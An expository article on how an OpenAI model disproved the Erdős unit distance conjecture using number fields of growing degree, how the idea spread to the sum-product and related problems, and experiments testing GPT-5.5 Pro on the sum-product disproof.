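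The constants in both theorems depend on the field, and the proofs do not show that they stay bounded along a sequence of fields of degree 2, such as Q(√2), Q(√3), Q(√5), .... There is also no obvious way to make the original construction work for such a sequence. Bloom and colleagues show that in every totally real field of degree d, the box of units has at most 10(5Y + 1)^(d−1) elements, so when d is bounded, their estimates fail for the same reason as in a single field. The conjecture for fields of bounded degree remains open.

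### The upper bound for unit distances

A construction can raise the lower bound for unit distances in the plane, but it cannot lower the upper bound of n^(4/3). Even under his most favourable assumptions, Sawin's version of the method gives an exponent below 1.243. Lowering the upper bound requires a different kind of argument, and the standard proof of that bound uses very little about circles.

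Senger gives a short version of that proof, due to Székely. Draw a circle of radius 1 around each of the n points. The points cut the circles into arcs, which are the edges of a graph whose vertices are the n points. Each unit distance puts two points on each other's circles, so the number E of edges is twice the number of unit distances. By a general inequality, any drawing in the plane of a graph with n vertices and more than 4n edges has at least E³/(100n²) crossings. Two circles of radius 1 cross at most twice, so there are at most n(n − 1) crossings. Together, these bounds give E ≤ 4.65 · n^(4/3).

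This argument uses only one geometric fact, that two of the curves cross at most twice. Shifted copies of the parabola y = x² cross at most once, so the same proof applies to them. Tao's grid, on his blog What's new, shows that the exponent 4/3 is correct for parabolas.

For example, a grid 10 wide and 100 high has 1,000 points and 3,675 pairs in which one point lies t to the right of the other and t² above it, for some positive whole number t. Doubling the width and quadrupling the height gives 8,000 points and 62,700 pairs. That is 8 times as many points and about 17 times as many pairs, close to the factor of 16 expected from the exponent 4/3.

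A proof of a better bound for unit distances has to use some difference between circles and parabolas. One arithmetic difference holds in grids but not in all point sets. A circle centred at one of the n points of a square grid passes through at most n^(o(1)) others, while the parabolas in Tao's grid pass through about n^(1/3). In the point sets from the OpenAI construction, however, circles also pass through a fixed power of n points.

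Senger tried to find a suitable difference in work done mostly between 2015 and 2021. He supposed that some set of n points has a constant times n^(4/3) unit distances and worked backwards through the crossing argument. In such a set, almost every arc must have about n^(2/3) crossings, and a fixed proportion of the points must have about n^(1/3) neighbours at distance 1. For a typical point p, the unit circles around two consecutive neighbours pass through p, and the crescents between those circles each contain about n^(2/3) points of the set.

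Senger hoped this crowding would force two points on some circle to lie closer together than the closest pair he had started with, which would be a contradiction. He got stuck at that step and gave up when Katz and Silier obtained results that seemed significantly stronger. The conditions on crossings and neighbours also hold in Tao's parabola grid, so any contradiction would have to come from the geometry of the circular arcs.

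## What made the idea portable?

The OpenAI proof uses fields of growing degree with bounded root discriminants, split primes, a pigeonhole argument on ideal classes, and CM fields. The table shows which of these ingredients each of three later results kept. The Mythos row describes the square-root construction that Tao explained on his blog, What's new.

| Result | Growing degree | Bounded root discriminant | Split primes | Pigeonholing on ideal classes | CM field |
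|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sawin's bound | yes | yes | yes, but splitting halfway is enough | yes, with a smaller loss | yes |
| Sum-product theorem | yes | yes | no | no | no, totally real |
| Mythos construction | yes | no, it grows | yes, but splitting halfway is enough | no, on the possible values of w·w̄ | yes |

The only ingredient all three share is number fields of growing degree. Most of the others address difficulties that only some of the problems have. CM fields matter for distances but not for sums and products, and Bloom and colleagues do not need to pigeonhole on ideal classes because they work with units. In the unit distance problem, bounded root discriminants affect only the size of the gain, since the Mythos construction beats the grid without them.

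A high degree does not help by itself, because each added dimension also brings losses. Each proof needs a gain that outweighs them, and the source of that gain can differ from problem to problem. It comes from choices of prime ideals for unit distances, from units for sums and products, and from the scarcity of squares modulo a prime in Pohoata's counterexample to Elekes's conjecture.

### How many hints would an expert need?

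In the paper by Alon and colleagues, Timothy Gowers, who runs an automatic theorem proving group at Cambridge, informally measures how hard a proof is to find by the length of the shortest sequence of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. He calls this "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts", after a standard measure of complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Experts could do without a hint of k bits by trying all 2^k possibilities, so Gowers suggests measuring the effort as about 2^k + t, where t is the time they need once they have the right hint. Ten bits give about a thousand possibilities, and thirty bits give about a billion.

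For the unit distance problem, Gowers starts with the hint to look for a counterexample. This hint would be worth one bit of information if a proof and a counterexample were equally likely, but he thinks it should count for more because most people thought the conjecture was true. He had worked on the problem a little and never thought of trying to disprove it. For someone who gave a counterexample a 5% chance, the hint would be worth about 4.3 bits.

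Gowers's next hint is to generalise Erdős's grid. He expects this would quickly lead an expert from the Gaussian integers to a totally real field with i adjoined. He then asked Sawin what would help such an expert further. Sawin suggested trying fields of increasing degree while keeping the norms of the prime ideals bounded, which he thought would allow substantial progress but probably not reduce the rest of the proof to an exercise.

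It seems to Gowers that the sequence of hints needed to find the disproof is fairly short, because many of the necessary ideas were already in the literature. He suspects that finding Guth and Katz's proof on distinct distances would take quite a bit more help, since several of its ideas had no obvious connection to the problem. He says he is speculating wildly, and algebraic number theory is not his field.

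Some experimental evidence supports his impression. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* reports that Xiao Ma, a postdoc at the University of Michigan, soon got the public model GPT-5.5 to disprove the conjecture by giving it a small hint. OpenAI's internal model solves the problem about half the time with the largest token budget.

Similar hints lead to the sum-product counterexample: look for a counterexample, generalise the Balog-Wooley example, and let the degree grow while the size of the units stays bounded. The OpenAI proof had already made the hint about the degree public, and it made a counterexample to another of Erdős's conjectures seem more plausible. This helps explain how the idea reached a second problem within a week. But short hints should also be easier to guess, so their length does not explain why nobody had found either counterexample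 earlier.

### Earlier uses of class field towers

The necessary number theory already existed before the disproof and had been applied to other problems. Lenstra had used infinite class field towers to construct error-correcting codes, which are sets of strings that differ in enough places for a receiver to correct transmission errors. Litsyn and Tsfasman had used lattices from these towers to pack equal spheres in high-dimensional space. Bounded root discriminants are useful in sphere packing for the same reason as in the unit distance proof. Many papers in coding theory followed. Belolipetsky and Lubotzky had used the towers to count lattices inside a fixed Lie group, a continuous group of symmetries.

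The pigeonhole step also had a precedent. Sawin compares it to an argument that Ellenberg and Venkatesh used, following a suggestion by Michel and Soundararajan, to bound part of the class group. That argument needed only two ideals of the same type, whose quotient gave one number with a small denominator. The unit distance proof needs exponentially many numbers.

Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had already used both the condition that makes primes split completely throughout a tower and the weaker condition that Sawin adopted.

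The ingredients of the sum-product proof were available too. Martinet published his towers in 1978 and Balog and Wooley published their example in 2017, so someone could have refuted the conjecture at any time after that.

Alon and colleagues point out a difference between these subjects that may explain the delay. Codes and sphere packings are inherently high-dimensional, so it is natural to try points from a high-dimensional lattice. The unit distance problem is set in the plane, so a solver first has to think of working in higher dimensions.

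OpenAI's model wrote early in its reasoning that the best point sets can always have algebraic coordinates, though perhaps of enormous degree. It added that the degree might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples".

### Reasons to look for a counterexample

In his comments on the proof, Bloom explains why people had missed it. A good mathematician would have had to meet four conditions at once:

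1. spend significant time on the unit distance conjecture;
2. seriously try to disprove it, although Erdős had often said that it was true;
3. believe that generalising the grid to other number fields was worth a lot of effort;
4. know enough class field theory to recognise that existing results supply the necessary towers.

Jacob Tsimerman came close. At Boris Alexeev's suggestion, he had briefly looked for a counterexample using varying fields of bounded degree. He thought of letting the degree increase, but he describes this as "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often fails. One has to choose the sizes of the primes and the window and how much splitting to require, and it is hard to keep any intuition about how these choices interact. He made no progress. He lacked the third condition, and calculations with fixed fields would not have encouraged him.

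Arul Shankar, who read the model's reasoning, reports that most of it went into constructing counterexamples rather than proving the upper bound. The model moved quickly through a wide range of ideas until it reached the crucial one, then worked out the proof quite methodically.

Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the nine authors, or people with similar expertise, could have found a counterexample a month earlier, in about the time they spent reading and thinking about the AI's solution. But without that solution, nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a group, and its members might not have agreed to work on the problem.

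Work on the sum-product conjecture partly supports Wood's view that a lack of motivation had been the main obstacle. Bloom and colleagues had considered fields of large degree before the OpenAI result. The result gave them a reason to return to these fields, and they had a proof within a week of the announcement. This evidence is imperfect because they also had the unit distance proof as a model, and Bloom and Sawin had seen it before it became public.

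Daniel Litt suggests two reasons why a famous problem with a short solution can stay open. People working on it may be attached to a wrong belief about the answer, or the solution may use ideas from a field that most of them don't know. Both reasons apply to the unit distance problem. Litt finds this uncomfortable because it suggests that mathematicians have missed some good results because of specialisation. He contrasts this with the approach of AI companies, which run a model on a list of problems and see which ones it solves. This gives attention to problems that no suitable expert would have chosen.

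The success of high-degree fields also encouraged mathematicians to use them in other ways. In July, *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* solved a problem about n points in a square, each with a line through it. The aim is to keep every point as far as possible from the other points' lines. Cohen, Pohoata and Zakharov had proved that the smallest of these distances is at most n^(−2/3+o(1)), but the best construction had achieved only about n^(−0.811).

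That construction required a large set of whole numbers in which no two differ by a perfect square. Such sets are hard to find, but a totally real field contains an easy example, the integers whose embeddings add up to 0. The difference of any two of them also has embeddings that add up to 0, so it cannot be a nonzero square, whose embeddings are all positive. This gives a distance of n^(−2/3−ε) for any fixed ε > 0 and all large n, so the exponent 2/3 is correct. The paper reused the setting of the earlier proofs but not their mechanism.

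### The people who carried it over

Bloom and Sawin worked on both the digested proof and the sum-product paper. Together they met Bloom's conditions for the second problem. Bloom and Zhelezov had already published on sum-product questions, and Sawin knew the number theory in detail. On 31 May, Bloom addressed his explanation of the two proofs to "the me-of-a-month-ago", who knew little algebraic number theory. He had learned what he needed while working with people who knew the subject.

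The digested proof made the idea easier to reuse. Alon and colleagues state their lemma on directions more generally than they need, partly for readers who want to modify or optimise the method. Their co-author Victor Wang says that checking went relatively smoothly because the argument takes only a few pages. People might have been less willing to spend time on the details of a longer one. Bloom and colleagues refer to the digested proof when they describe the split primes in their own first attempt.

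Mathematicians outside the original group soon used the idea too. Pohoata announced the counterexample to Elekes's conjecture on 1 June, five days after the sum-product paper. He did part of the work at a combinatorics conference in Mytilene, Greece, from 25 to 29 May, and thanks Bloom, Sawin, Solymosi and Roche-Newton, among others, for discussions. Solymosi and Roche-Newton later published related counterexamples. Personal contact probably helped the idea spread, but it can't have been essential, because an AI model also found the sum-product counterexample without mathematical guidance.

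### Eight attempts by GPT-5.5 Pro

In July, Huang tested whether GPT-5.5 Pro could disprove the sum-product conjecture by itself. He used a version from 23 April, about four weeks before OpenAI announced the unit distance result, and turned off web search and other tools, so the model had no public source for either counterexample.

Huang told the model in the system prompt that someone had recently proved the theorem and that mathematicians accepted the result. In the first prompt, Huang gave the full statement, that there are arbitrarily large sets of real numbers that beat the conjectured bound by a fixed power, and asked for a detailed plan. Huang then asked for a complete proof in the second prompt, and in the third asked the model to look for errors and present a final version. None of the prompts mentioned number fields.

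Seven of the eight attempts produced correct proofs, which Huang checked himself. The output of the eighth attempt described a gap in its own argument. Huang also recorded how many reasoning tokens each stage used. These tokens are the pieces of text that a model generates while working on an answer.

| Stage | Average of the seven successful attempts | Unsuccessful attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 62,500 | 61,800 |
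| Proof | 45,300 | 64,000 |
| Review | 17,400 | 56,400 |
| Total | 125,300 | 182,200 |

The eight attempts, seven of which succeeded, used an average of 132,400 tokens each, or 151,300 tokens per correct proof. The unsuccessful attempt used the most tokens because the model was still trying to complete the argument during the review. One successful attempt began with a plan that didn't work, and the model found a workable approach only in the second stage.

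All seven proofs use totally real fields of growing degree with bounded root discriminants. Five of them multiply a set of units U by a set of integers P, as Bloom and colleagues do, but most differ in how they deal with products up that coincide. Huang considers one solution particularly elegant. It adds a whole number q to every element of P. If u(q + p) = u′(q + p′) for different units u and u′, then

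q = (u′p′ − up)/(u − u′),

so each possible coincidence rules out at most one value of q. Only finitely many values are excluded, and any other q works. This replaces the lemma about the golden ratio.

The other two proofs use no units at all. For a small number p > 0, here an exponent and not a prime, they take all integers of the field whose embeddings y₁, …, y_d satisfy

|y₁|^p + … + |y_d|^p ≤ T^p · d.

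This condition allows some embeddings to be very large if others are small, much as happens when an integer is multiplied by a unit. The sum of two such integers satisfies the same condition with T replaced by 2^(1/p) · T, and their product satisfies it with p replaced by p/2 and T by T².

The gain comes from the region that contains the products. For small p, its volume is smaller than the square of the original region's volume by a factor of about 2√(π/p) per dimension. When p = 0.01, this factor is about 35, which is more than the factor of about 29 lost to the discriminant in the tower of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. The region for the sums is 2^100 times as large per dimension as the original one, but a sufficiently large T compensates for that, as a large X does in the human proof. The hard part is showing that the lattice point counts behave like the volumes, but the proof does not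 need the theory of units.

Huang's prompts included only the first of Gowers's hints, stated as an established fact. That was usually enough for the model to find fields of growing degree without having seen the unit distance proof. Much of the difficulty of this conjecture therefore seems to have been deciding to look for a counterexample and continuing to look. A solver who did not know the answer might have taken a failed plan as evidence that the conjecture was true.

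The experiment does not measure how hard that decision was. Huang suggests removing the hint by asking for a proof in some attempts and a disproof in others, at about twice the cost. But that estimate assumes someone has already picked a problem a model can solve. Anyone working through a long list of open problems would also have to separate correct proofs from faulty ones and pay for attempts that could not succeed.

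Two other AI disproofs are weaker evidence of how hard the transfer was. Sébastien Bubeck published a conversation in which Boris Alexeev gave GPT-5.5 Pro the unit distance proof and told it to use the same approach, which Huang regards as a substantial hint. Anthropic's Claude Mythos produced the proof in *A counterexample to the Erdős–Szemerédi n^(2−ε) sum–product bound over R*. That proof also multiplies a box of integers by units, and it gives a saving of 0.00001, about 11 times the value in the original human paper. Levent Alpöge announced it as an autonomous result, but Anthropic has not reported how many attempts it took or what they cost.

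### New idea or known ideas combined?

Understanding AI says OpenAI's model cleverly combined existing ideas from several fields but introduced no new technique. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls the result innovative because it applied ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully used on the problem before. Shankar goes further and says the proof shows current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out.

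The same question arises for the human proof. A satirical post on Computational Complexity treats the sum-product disproof as a surprising achievement for humans. It says that the right combination of ideas was hard to find, and that combining known ideas is hard to distinguish from having new ones.

OpenAI's write-up makes it harder to tell which parts were new. Wood notes that it does not properly cite closely related earlier work, although the model was in some sense familiar with all of it. In a human paper, missing citations would suggest that the author had found the ideas independently. Based on the model's reasoning, Wang thinks it probably used the work of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna.

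According to Alon and colleagues, the proof's new step was to let the degree of the field go to infinity in the unit distance problem. Others had already counted numbers of absolute value 1 in a fixed CM field, and the towers, split primes and pigeonhole argument all had precedents. The new step is also the one step that all three later results in the table kept.

Bloom thinks specialists can learn from the unit distance disproof that constructions from number theory can achieve much more in discrete geometry than they had suspected. He expects some of them to be disappointed that it contains no powerful geometric tool or unexpected structural result, as a proof of the conjecture probably would have. Its contribution therefore differs from that of Guth and Katz's work on distinct distances, which gave combinatorial geometry new tools that led to the solution of many other problems.
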